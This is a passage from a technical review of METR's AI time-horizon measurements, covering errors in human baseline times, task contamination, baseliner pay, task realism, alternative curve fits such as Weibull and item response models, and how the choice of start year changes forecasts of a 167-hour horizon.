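### How far the errors carry into the trend

In a reanalysis dated 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler traced how errors of this kind affect the final results. ErnestScribbler first treated each human time as uncertain, allowing for the small number of attempts, the failures, and the tasks that nobody completed, and then carried that uncertainty through the fits to each AI model's horizon and from there to the doubling time.

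The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 4.97 doublings short of 167 hours, so at 131 days per doubling, a 10% change in the doubling time would move the forecast date by 65 days.

Individual horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14% when the analysis included uncertainty in the human times. The variances of independent errors add, so this uncertainty adds about 30% to the variance that METR already reports (1.14² − 1 = 0.30). The sampling of tasks and the variation between runs therefore remain the larger sources of random error.

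Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks then count as longer and the AI models get credit for harder work. If all horizons rose by that much, the 167-hour date would come 47 to 73 days earlier, again assuming that horizons double every 131 days.

The largest change came from assuming that all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another. This could happen if METR's baseliners as a group were unusually fast or slow. Such an error would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3 and move the date by 157 days. More attempts by the same kind of people would not reduce the error, because those attempts would share the bias.

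The only bias ErnestScribbler could not test was whether stronger baseliners took the harder tasks. No reply from METR to the request for data appears under the post. By the arithmetic above, even a fourfold difference in speed between the people on one-minute and eight-hour tasks would reduce the doubling time only from 131 days to 107. Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2023 has a larger effect, reducing it to 89 days.

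*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* takes human failures into account by measuring the task length up to which an AI model succeeds more often than METR's baseliners did. The model's success curve crosses a similar curve for people at that length. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Extending the trend gives human-level horizons in roughly 2026 to 2027, with wide uncertainty.

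Much of the difference comes from the slopes of the two curves. Suppose the log-odds of success fall by b per doubling of task length for the AI model and by a smaller amount, c, for people. Raising the AI model's ability by one unit then moves its 50% horizon by 1/b doublings, but moves the point where the curves cross by 1/(b − c). If c is 72% of b, the crossing point moves 3.6 times as fast as the horizon, which matches the ratio of the two doubling times, 6.8 months and 1.9 months. This multiple grows without limit as c approaches b, so the result depends heavily on how steeply human success declines on long tasks. METR's records mix people who could not do a task with people who chose to drop it. Excluding those who chose to stop would probably make the human curve flatter and the crossing point's doubling time longer.

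### Tasks that AI models may have seen

An AI model may pass a test task because its training data contained the answer. This *contamination* can make the trend steeper as well as raise its level, because developers train newer models on later data, which may contain more of the tasks and solutions.

Many of METR's tasks carry some risk of contamination. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite to METR's contamination ratings. Eleven had public solutions and another ten had public problems without public solutions, so 60% of the matched families carried some risk. Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's paper, had earlier counted by task and found a similar share, 63%. Of 91 rated tasks, 35 had public solutions (18 of them easy to memorise) and another 22 had public problems.

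abstractapplic tried to remove the problem by keeping only the tasks that METR had rated fully private, meaning that as far as METR knew nobody else had seen or used them. The refitted trend did not reach month-long tasks until mid-2039, or mid-2032 with only the AI models since GPT-4o. These dates were years later than METR's and seemed to show that its forecast depended on leaked tasks.

The filter had also removed every task from outside HCAST, including the 66 short software actions (SWAA). The three oldest AI models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, had not passed any private HCAST task, so they no longer had a horizon, and abstractapplic dropped them. The calculation also used a target of 730 hours, the total hours in a month, whereas METR uses 167 hours, a month of work. The larger target adds 2.1 doublings, or about 14 months at METR's doubling time of 207 days, although abstractapplic thought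 the choice made little difference to the results.

Replying under the post, Kwa estimated how much precision the filter had cost. For a line through n points, the standard error of the slope is

σ / (s · √n)

where σ is the typical error in each point's height and s is the spread of the points along the horizontal axis. Here a point's height is the logarithm of an AI model's horizon, and its position on the axis is the release date. Keeping 32 of 170 tasks makes each horizon noisier by a factor of √(170/32), or 2.3. Without the short tasks, the trend can only use AI models from GPT-4 onwards, which covers two years instead of six, so s falls to a third. Multiplying 2.3 by 3 gives error bars on the slope about 6.9 times as wide as the original ones. Kwa's estimate leaves n alone, so the loss of three AI models would widen them a little more.

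The private tasks alone give a very imprecise estimate of the trend. METR's published doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240, is equivalent to 1.8 doublings a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.2. Multiplying the distance from the estimate to each end of the interval by this factor of 6.9 gives roughly 0.1 to 4.8 doublings a year, or a doubling time between 77 days and 11 years. When Kwa ran METR's own code on the private HCAST tasks alone, the code failed because the slope was sometimes negative. With those errors suppressed, the 80% interval for the arrival of month-long tasks ran from early 2026 to mid-2047.

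A refit this imprecise would probably be consistent with METR's trend even if contamination had doubled the growth rate. The 2039 date was therefore not evidence against the trend, just as a date of 2029 from the same 32 tasks would not have supported it. A reanalysis can refute a trend only if its interval excludes that trend. Megan Kinniment, another METR researcher, had seen the same problem in an early chart that used only HCAST tasks and AI models released within six months of one another. When the chart was extended by 12 months, the 95% interval for the horizon ran from 30 minutes to two years. METR wrote the short tasks largely to fix this.

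abstractapplic put the short tasks and the three old AI models back, and corrected the dates to mid-2030 for the whole trend and mid-2029 for AI models since GPT-4o. The change from the unfiltered fits was about half a year and two years. With the same tasks Kwa found a doubling time of about eight months, against seven in the paper. These results make it less likely that contamination explains most of the trend, but the intervals are still wide, and the short tasks are not ideal either. Kwa says Claude wrote many of them.

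To test for contamination without discarding most of the data, analysts could keep every task and add a term to each AI model's curve for whether the solution is public. If contamination steepens the trend, the advantage on public tasks should grow from one generation of AI models to the next. The test would be rough, because there are only 35 such tasks and METR cannot be sure that its private tasks stayed private.

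### The baseliners and their pay

Witkin considers contamination a minor problem compared with the way METR collected the human times. METR recruited the HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. They typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. The 140 baseliners made 563 attempts, about four each. Witkin argues that a few people per task from one social circle cannot represent software engineers in general, let alone people in general.

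That is a sound objection to any statement that an AI model matches "a human" on tasks of a given length. It matters less for the doubling time, which changes only if the gap in speed between METR's contacts and other engineers is wider on long tasks than on short ones. Kinniment ranks METR's claims similarly. She is most confident that the trend on these tasks is exponential, less confident in the doubling time, even less in the exact horizons, and least confident that any of this applies to real software work. Money also limited the number of people per task. Kwa writes that by May 2025 METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining alone.

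Witkin's other objection is that METR paid baseliners by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. The rate was $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for speed and success. Anyone who completed a task received a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest person received the full hourly rate multiplied by the same average.

Suppose a baseliner is paid $75 an hour for a task that takes four hours on average. Finishing first in two hours would earn $150 in wages, $150 for success and, if the bonuses can be combined, $300 for being fastest, a total of $600. Taking eight hours would earn $600 in wages and $150 for success, a total of $750. The slower pace earns more for the task but much less per hour, about $94 against $300. A baseliner with other paid work waiting would therefore gain by hurrying, while one with nothing else to do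 would gain by taking longer. The scheme could have slowed some people down, though it did not simply reward delay.

Slow work would lengthen the human times and the horizons, while leaving out failed attempts shortens both. There is no reason to assume that these effects cancel, because nobody has measured how the pay affects the times. METR or another organization could measure this by giving the same tasks to two similar groups of people, paying one by the hour and the other a fixed sum for each success.

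A reader made a similar suggestion in the comments at Transformer, which published an edited version of Witkin's essay, and urged critics to write down specific predictions that METR could test. The reader also cited a follow-up in which METR compared time horizons across several domains, as evidence that the trend isn't limited to one set of tasks. Witkin replied that many of the human times in that study were annotators' guesses, that its tasks were just as unrealistic, and that AI companies train their models heavily on all of these benchmarks. He argued that agreement between the benchmarks adds little evidence because their errors are related. He maintained that people should learn nothing from METR's chart, except perhaps that AI is improving at software engineering, which few people doubt.

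Witkin is right that benchmarks with shared faults only weakly confirm one another, but the chart can still contain information about the speed of progress. In Lee's figures, METR's horizon rises from four minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of 180. Slow or unrepresentative baseliners could produce that rise only if they inflated the times of 12-hour tasks about 180 times more than those of four-minute tasks. Contamination is a more serious threat to the slope because it can grow with each new AI model, although Witkin treats it as the smaller problem.

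### The realism of the tasks

Witkin also argues that the tasks are too artificial, and draws much of the case from METR's own paper. Because a program scores each task, the set excludes work that requires judgement about what a good result is. No task involves other agents, few limit the resources an agent can use or penalise a single mistake, and the environment usually changes only when the agent changes it. METR rated its longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors, and no AI model in the original study passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

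The 30% figure describes AI models up to early 2025, and a low success rate on messy tasks measures how well models perform at a given time. The forecast depends on whether success on messy tasks rises more slowly than on other tasks. METR reported similar but noisier trends on various subsets of its tasks, which is some evidence that the rate of improvement doesn't differ, though all the subsets came from the same machine-scored suite.

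*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* raises a related objection about the tasks' lack of context. METR designed them to need little background knowledge, which reduces the disadvantage of outside baseliners but also removes the familiarity with a codebase that helps programmers in ordinary jobs. The paper suggests using tasks with as much context as a normal software job and timing people who already have that context. This would cost far more per task, since METR would have to find or train such people.

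METR has since partly addressed its critics' concerns about realism. According to Newsroom America, its November 2026 evaluations include tasks that call for judgement. In one, AI models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support the view that progress on machine-scored tasks overstates progress elsewhere, but a single round of testing cannot show how fast the gap is closing.

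### Few tasks near the frontier

Even if the human times were perfect, a leading AI model's score would depend on a small number of tasks. The curve puts the model's chance of success close to 100% on very short tasks and close to 0% on very long ones, so the tasks near the model's horizon have the most effect on the horizon estimate. A critic on the forum LessWrong counted only 14 tasks in the original suite that were between one and four hours long, the range that contained the leading models' horizons for most of 2025.

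The choice of tasks can affect a model's score, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model passed roughly 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only about one hour because it passed none of those that take two to four hours. That range had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity exercises in which the agent has to break into a system and find a hidden string. The critic suspected that Anthropic had held back on training its models for such work because of the potential for misuse. If so, the score partly reflects Anthropic's policy on cybersecurity training.

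The same scarcity would make the chart easy to game. METR has published a description of every HCAST task, and most of those in the relevant range were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning engineering. A company could train on similar problems and raise its models' time horizons without making them better at long tasks in general. The critic did not accuse anyone of doing this deliberately, but AI companies have other reasons to train for these skills, and that training would also raise the measured horizons.

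A rough calculation shows how much each task affects the horizon. If tasks near the horizon are evenly spread, with r per doubling of length, an AI model whose horizon is twice as long passes r more tasks. Each extra task passed therefore raises the horizon by 1/r of a doubling. The 14 tasks between one and four hours span two doublings, so r = 7. One extra success then raises the horizon by 10%, two by 22%, and all six of the tasks between two and four hours by 81%. At 131 days per doubling, those six tasks are equivalent to 112 days of progress. METR's weighting reduces the effect when the tasks belong to one family, but tasks in different families can still test the same skill.

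This is a strong reason to distrust a small lead of one AI model over another. Other readers replied that it is a weaker objection to the long-run trend, because that trend covers six years of AI models. The horizons of the early models depend on tasks that take seconds or minutes, so a gap in the suite at two to four hours cannot have produced their part of the line. A shortage of tasks at the top of the range distorts a forecast most when the forecaster starts the trend late, in 2024 or 2025, and infers an acceleration from the last few points.

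METR's staff have given the same warning about those points. After METR released its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody could tell from the chart whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. The longer tasks that METR added in November should help, but they also make the result depend more on estimated human times. Measuring the human time for a task of several weeks would require several skilled people to spend weeks on it, and some would fail.

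## Refitting the curve that gives each AI model its score

METR's logistic curve summarizes each AI model's results with two numbers, a height and a slope, which are enough only under strong assumptions. Difficulty has to rise by the same amount each time the time a task takes a human doubles, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. Repeated runs on a task have to be independent, so that a pass on the first run does not make a pass on the second more likely than the task's length already implies. METR also estimates each AI model's slope separately, using only that model's runs. Barry, Nguyen and Fithian and others have relaxed these assumptions and refitted METR's data. Their curves change some horizons by a third or more, but all of them still show an exponential trend.

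### Failures on easy tasks

In a March 2026 research note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Barry found that the curve reacts strongly to tasks far from an AI model's horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. METR picks the curve that makes the observed results most likely. In effect, each run adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to the actual result. A failure adds 0.69 where the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, and 6.9 where it predicted 99.9%. One failure on a trivial task therefore counts as much as ten near the horizon, and the fit flattens the whole curve to reduce that penalty.

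Barry showed the effect by editing the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The edited results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The edit raised b from about 0.41 to about 0.65 in the equation log-odds = a − b · log2(human time). No other AI model's 50% horizon fell substantially. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks, and the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the right-hand side of its curve.

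The mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 had also flattened the curves. METR's program was maximising

C · (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

where β is the slope and the log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the runs. The β² term is the regularisation penalty. It pulls slopes towards zero, and with C set to 10 it was strong enough to matter. METR now sets C to 100,000, which leaves the penalty with no practical effect.

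A flatter curve lengthens the time horizons of strong AI models and shortens those of weak ones. The fit roughly preserves an AI model's average success across the suite, so the flatter curve still passes through about the same point near the middle of the range of task lengths. Suppose that point is at eight minutes, and a strong AI model has log-odds of 1.5 there, an 82% chance of success. If the log-odds fall by b = 0.6 with each doubling of task length, they reach zero, a 50% chance of success, after 1.5/0.6 = 2.5 doublings, at 45 minutes. With b = 0.55, they reach zero after 2.73 doublings, at 53 minutes. For a weak AI model with log-odds of −1.5 at eight minutes, the same change shortens the horizon from 85 seconds to 72.

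Correcting the mistake lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, changed earlier ones less, and generally raised 80% horizons. The mistake had therefore made the trend slightly too steep. The correction has little effect on forecasts. If the horizon of the newest AI model on a two-year trend line drops by 20% and that of the oldest is unchanged, the doubling time rises from 131 days to 139.

### Eleven other curves

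After finding one mistake, Barry looked for other choices that might matter as much and fitted eleven alternative curves. Several are less affected by failures on easy tasks. One multiplies every predicted chance of success by 0.995, so even a trivial task is predicted to fail once in 200 runs. Another replaces the logistic shape with a Cauchy curve, which approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly. Others minimise squared error instead of logarithmic loss, which reduces the penalty for a confident miss from about ten times the penalty for a miss at 50% to about four times. The most flexible alternatives have no fixed shape. For example, a rolling average takes the success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of each length.

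For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable alternative fits gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of about 2. Across recent AI models, these fits lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%, generally staying within METR's wide confidence intervals. If horizons double every 131 days, cutting every horizon by 35% would delay a forecast by 81 days.

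Barry used *cross-validation*, which tests a curve on data not used to fit it, to find out which curve predicts best. He removed one AI model's runs on one task family, fitted the curve to that model's other runs, predicted the missing results and repeated this for every family. Removing single tasks would have made the test too easy, because close variants of the missing task would have stayed in the data.

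The curve that did best on both of Barry's measures was a logistic with one slope for all AI models. METR's penalty pulled slopes towards zero, and Barry initially thought it might make more sense to pull them towards their average. Predictions kept improving the harder he pulled, until every slope was the same, probably because an AI model's own runs contain too little information to estimate its slope well. Claude Opus 4.6 had an unusually shallow slope, so using the shared slope cuts its 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8.4 and raises its 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to 96.

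### Allowing for noisy task lengths

Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, since they put some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones. Barry expects most of the longest listed times to be too long, because extreme values in noisy data are usually exaggerated. As a check, he lowered every human time above eight hours to eight. This cut the 50% horizons of recent AI models by 10–15% and had less effect on older models and on 80% horizons. Some horizons still came out above eight hours, so a few wildly overestimated task times cannot fully explain the long horizons.

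He also tried SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". He first measured the noise. About 80% of single human attempts came within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates came within a factor of four. He then added more noise of the same kind to the human times, refitted the curve to 200 altered data sets at each noise level, and recorded how the horizon grew. He extended that relationship back to zero noise to estimate the horizon without it. For Claude Opus 4.6, doubling the variance of the noise raised the 50% horizon by about 56% on average. Removing the original noise therefore means dividing 12 hours by 1.56, which gives 7 hours 38 minutes.

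The table shows four curves for Claude Opus 4.6. The unadjusted values follow from the percentage changes that Barry reports.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 50%, adjusted for noise | 80% horizon | 80%, adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope (METR's) | 11.9 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 min | 76 min |
| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 min | 85 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 min | 90 min |
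| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 min | 74 min |

After the adjustment, the four 50% horizons are within about an hour of one another. The shared slope barely changes, which suggests that most of the distortion had not affected it. These values are all imprecise. In some of the noisier data sets the horizon did not change, and in others it more than doubled, so Barry cannot rule out a true reduction of between 0% and 60%. For 80% horizons, he guesses an increase of about 20%, but it could be as much as 50%. METR's 50% horizons for the newest AI models are therefore probably too long, and its 80% horizons too short.

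The choice of tasks affected the horizons more than the choice of curve did. When Barry dropped the 34 tasks with public solutions, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other AI models' horizons changed by 5–10%. Four RE-Bench problems accounted for almost all of the drop. Claude Opus 4.6 passed at least 86% of its runs on each, compared with between 0% and 50% for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the result only shows how much a handful of tasks can change a model's horizon. He still considers the task distribution the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons.

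### Letting tasks of the same length differ

Barry's alternatives still predict an AI model's success from a task's length alone, and most of them treat each AI model separately. Nguyen and Fithian fitted all 26 AI models together, in two steps. The first replaces log human time with a curve that every AI model shares:

log-odds of success = a_j − b · f(log2 t)

Here a_j is the ability of AI model j, b is the slope shared by all models, t is the human time, and f converts human time into difficulty. If f is a straight line, this is the shared-slope logistic, their baseline. They make f a *spline*, a smooth curve built from cubic pieces, that can bend but never fall. They also fix its value at the shortest and longest tasks, because otherwise stretching f and shrinking b would give identical predictions. Barry had tried a separate spline for each AI model and found no improvement, probably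 because each had so little data.

The second step is an item response model, which gives every task its own difficulty θ:

log-odds of success = a_j − b · θ_i

θ_i = f(log2 t_i) + (family effect) + (task effect)

The two effects let a whole family, or a single task, be harder or easier than its length suggests. Both effects average zero, and their typical size can change with length. Nguyen and Fithian fit the model by alternating between estimating the difficulties and refitting f.

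The item response model also drops the assumption that runs are independent. Under the baseline curve, an AI model's runs on a task should all have the same outcome about 60% of the time, but in METR's data they do 83% of the time. This may be because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, or because an AI model has a particular strength or blind spot on one task. The item response model accounts for the first with the task and family effects, and for the second with a correlation between repeated runs. If that correlation were 0.5, eight runs would carry as much information as about 1.8 independent runs (8/(1 + 7 × 0.5)).

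This failure has only a limited effect on METR's own results. According to Barry, METR's fit gives each task one success rate and one weight, regardless of how many runs it had. METR's intervals also do not treat eight runs on a task as eight separate tasks, because the bootstrap resamples whole families and tasks.

If tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, "the 80% horizon" has two meanings. The *typical horizon* is the length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The *marginal horizon* is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a random task of that length. Suppose a model has an 80% chance, or log-odds of 1.386, on a one-hour task of average difficulty, and that half of one-hour tasks lower its log-odds by 3 while the other half raise them by 3. Its chances are then 17% and 99%, which average 58%. One hour is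 its typical 80% horizon, but its marginal 80% horizon must be shorter. If its chance on the average task were 50%, the same spread would give 5% and 95%, which average 50%, so the two definitions agree for the 50% horizon.

The marginal horizon is the useful one for someone who is about to hand over a task and knows only how long it would take a person. Nguyen and Fithian compute it, though not under that name, by averaging the success probability over the spread of task difficulties. The terms "marginal" and "typical" come from Moss, who mistook METR's 80% figure for a typical horizon. METR's staff consider it closer to marginal because the runs near one hour on METR's curve include both hard and easy tasks. Estimates of the marginal horizon differ widely. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss estimated 5 minutes and METR's curve gave 42. An item response model by Barry put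 recent 80% horizons at about twice METR's.

### Twelve scores on unseen tasks

Nguyen and Fithian's cross-validation leaves out a fifth of the task families at a time, for all AI models at once. Barry removed only one AI model's runs at a time, so the other models' results on the same family were still in the data when he tested the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian's stricter split matters more for a flexible shared curve, which could otherwise be fitted to the missing tasks through those results.

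They score the predictions with *proper scoring rules*, which give the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability. The Brier score, for example, is the squared gap between the prediction and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so lower is better. If the true chance is 70%, a prediction of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while an overconfident prediction of 90% has an expected score of 0.25. The log score is the logarithmic loss that METR minimises in its own fit.

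The other two scores test the horizons directly. At the 80% level, each failure on a task shorter than the 80% horizon adds a penalty of 0.8, and each success on a longer task adds 0.2. Raising the horizon past a task with exactly an 80% chance of success adds an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.8 for the possible failure and removes 0.8 × 0.2 for the possible success. These cancel, so the expected total is lowest when the horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 80%. The 50% version works the same way. Because a score at a single level is noisy, Nguyen and Fithian average each one over nearby levels, such as 75% to 85%.

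Each of the four scores is calculated with three weightings, giving twelve measures. One weighting counts every task equally, another counts every task family equally, and METR's square-root weighting lies between them. The shared spline and the item response model both beat the baseline on all twelve measures. The baseline beats METR's original curve on eleven. METR's curve does better only on the 50% score with every task weighted equally, though the 50% score concerns the number METR publishes.

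Most of the improvement comes from AI models in the middle of the ability range. For most individual AI models, the interval around the improvement includes zero, so the case for the new curves depends on pooling all 26.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Those gains come from the shape of f. In Nguyen and Fithian's fit, difficulty rises almost linearly with the log of human time over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. METR's 20-minute tasks are only slightly harder for AI models than its 3-minute ones. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

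Horizons inside the flat stretch are also hard to estimate precisely, because a small gain in ability changes them a lot. If difficulty rises there at a quarter of its usual rate, a gain that would double the horizon elsewhere multiplies it by 16. For six AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's refit changes the estimates substantially and moves some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. Most of the misfit involves AI models from the GPT-4 era. Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly match the baseline for the strongest AI models.

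A forecaster who starts from the newest AI models can therefore mostly ignore the flat stretch. It matters more to a doubling time estimated from 2023 onward, because the early end of that trend line depends on the horizons of GPT-4-era models.

Nguyen and Fithian then set human time aside and plotted the abilities a_j, which the item response model estimates from each AI model's results on every task. After rescaling to METR's units, the abilities almost matched METR's published points, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). A high R² is partly expected, because they chose two constants to get the best match and any two measures that rise together correlate well. Surprisingly, though, the abilities match METR's points more closely than the item response model's own time horizons do. METR's straight-line assumption barely distorts its estimate of ability, because the flat stretch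 covers only part of the range and ability depends on the whole suite. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the assumptions that growth is exponential, that the tasks represent real software work, that one number each is enough for difficulty and ability, and that human time means the same thing for every task. They test only how well human time predicts difficulty and whether equal jumps in the horizon mean equal gains.

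### Whether the curve creates the trend

*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), the LessWrong post that counted 14 tasks between one and four hours long, makes the more radical objection that the logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost by itself. The post still gets a straight trend line when it ignores which tasks each AI model passed and uses only overall accuracy, the list of task lengths and the same slope of 0.7 for every model.

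The calculation is informative, but it does not show that the logistic shape is responsible. A reader pointed out in a reply that if task lengths are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, almost any curve gives the same 50% horizon. Suppose the tasks run evenly from one second to eight hours, which is 14.8 doublings, and an AI model passes 60% of them. If it passes all the shorter tasks and none of the longer ones, its horizon is 8.9 doublings above one second, or about eight minutes. A logistic curve gives nearly the same answer because it is symmetrical around its midpoint. Each further 6.8 percentage points of accuracy doubles the horizon, so exponential growth requires accuracy to rise steadily over time. No choice of curve can guarantee that, and the trend would have gone flat if AI models had made no progress for a year.

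Two people checked this with other curves in the comments under *How to game the METR plot*. A METR employee fitted straight lines to success against log human time and still found an exponential trend, though some fits were very poor and the error bars were huge. Another commenter used a *nonparametric* method, which assumes no overall shape. It used local linear regression on tasks of similar length to estimate the chance of success at each point on a fine grid of task lengths. The commenter treated every length at which the data could not rule out a 50% chance as a plausible horizon, and took the median of these as the estimate.

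The resulting intervals were somewhat wider than METR's, and the overall trend was similar. The intervals were wider because the refit dropped the logistic shape, and assuming that shape lets tasks far from the horizon help locate it. The commenter also noted that on a logarithmic scale, even changing individual estimates by 75–150% would not alter the overall trend. This was a quick check with a chart that nobody has written up as a full analysis, but Barry's shape-free curves for Claude Opus 4.6 likewise stay within a factor of about 1.5 of the others.

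The exponential trend also depends on the choice of scale. Another comment under the post lists overall scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. The nine-point gain from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to roughly a tripling of the time horizon, but a chart of raw scores would have shown modest gains over the year.

In 2026 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum took this argument further. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 one of 293. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute gap between them would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Claude Opus 4.5. The critic finds this absurd and concludes that no available scale can measure how much better one AI model is than another. This is a good argument against calling AI "twice as capable" when its horizon doubles, but it doesn't affect a forecast of when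 the horizon will reach 167 hours, which needs only the horizon and its trend.

The same critic raised a second problem that could affect the forecast. METR's suite combines very short single-step tasks with much longer ones that require many steps. A small improvement at each step may sharply raise success on the long tasks. If success on them does respond more strongly to ability, steady progress would look like an acceleration around 2024, when AI models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. This would also help explain why perfect results on short tasks lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, since one slope has to fit both groups. Analysts could test this by giving each group its own slope. In his note, Barry lists slopes that vary by task among the changes he could not make.

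### Horizons at high reliability

Curves that agree at 50% can disagree enormously at 99%, the level that much unsupervised work requires. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which comes from the study of how long patients or machines survive:

chance of success = exp(−(λt)^k)

The number λ sets how quickly failures occur, and k sets how the risk changes as a task goes on. With k = 1 the risk is constant, and with k below 1 it falls. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. Because of this result, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) abandons his earlier suggestion that AI agents face a constant risk of failure.

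A falling risk is only one possible explanation for these values. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would also give k below 1, even if the risk within each task were constant, because the hard tasks would account for most of the early failures. METR's table records how long a task takes people, but not when an AI agent went wrong.

The Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well, with each fitting better for seven of the 14 AI models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical programming puzzles, also found that logistic and exponential-decay curves ranked AI models almost identically and gave horizons of similar size. At 99%, however, Ord reports a Weibull horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic one. On a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, an AI model with a 50% horizon of two hours has a 99% horizon of about six seconds.

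METR's data are not enough to show which curve is right. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no AI model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero. A 99% horizon read off METR's curve therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve.

### Choosing a curve

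Performance on held-out tasks is the natural basis for choosing a curve, since a more flexible curve always fits the data used to estimate it at least as well. By that standard, the shared slope is a better default than METR's separate slopes, and Nguyen and Fithian's shared spline is better still. METR kept the simple curve mostly for practical reasons. It wanted a method that readers could easily follow, it had too few tasks to estimate many more parameters, and it runs about 300,000 logistic fits to produce its results. METR does recommend a spline to anyone with a larger benchmark who wants horizons at higher success rates.

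Held-out tasks often fail to separate the candidates, though. In Barry's test, METR's original curve, the corrected one, the Weibull curve and a local regression all scored about equally well. The analyst then has to check whether the score is still a time horizon. A time horizon is a task length, so success has to fall as tasks get longer and cross 50% at one identifiable point. Local regression doesn't guarantee either, and when Barry added noise to the human times, some of his local fits never crossed 50%. Nguyen and Fithian's abilities summarise performance well but fail this check because they are not in hours. Nguyen and Fithian write that a curve which estimates ability should not be called a "time horizon" if difficulty does not rise evenly with log human time.

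Forecasting when a model will reach a 167-hour horizon requires using f, which relates task length to difficulty, to convert ability back into hours at lengths where no data exist. METR's task suite stops at 30 hours, about 2.5 doublings short of 167. If ability grows steadily and difficulty keeps rising at its average rate per doubling of task length, those doublings take 131 days each, or 324 days in total. If difficulty rises half as fast beyond 30 hours, they take 162 days in total, and if it rises twice as fast, they take 649. These three versions of f differ only beyond 30 hours, so they fit METR's present tasks equally well.

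## Testing the trend line and its extrapolation

Even if every published time horizon were exact, the forecast would still depend on which starting year the analyst picks, which AI models they include, and whether they fit a straight line, a line with a bend, or a curve.

### The start date

METR published three doubling times in January 2026, each based on a different starting year. The table below uses each one to project when the time horizon would reach 167 hours, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025. Reaching 167 hours would take 4.97 doublings.

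| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Days needed | 167-hour horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 976 | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 650 | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 440 | February 2027 |

All three rows are defensible. A forecaster who thinks one steady process has driven progress since GPT-2 should use the whole series, because a longer series gives a more precise slope. If the forecaster thinks something changed in 2024, they should drop the older AI models, because the earlier slope no longer applies.

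The horizons show why the dates differ so much. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 5, about half a doubling in 14 months. Over the next 18 months it rose to 320 minutes, which is six doublings at 93 days each. A trend that starts in 2024 is steep because it begins as the slow period ends, while one that starts in 2023 averages the slow and fast periods and fits neither well.

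The time scale may exaggerate the surge a little. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and 2.6 of the six doublings fall in that range. But their estimates of ability, which don't use minutes, still line up closely with METR's points, so the time scale can't explain most of the surge.

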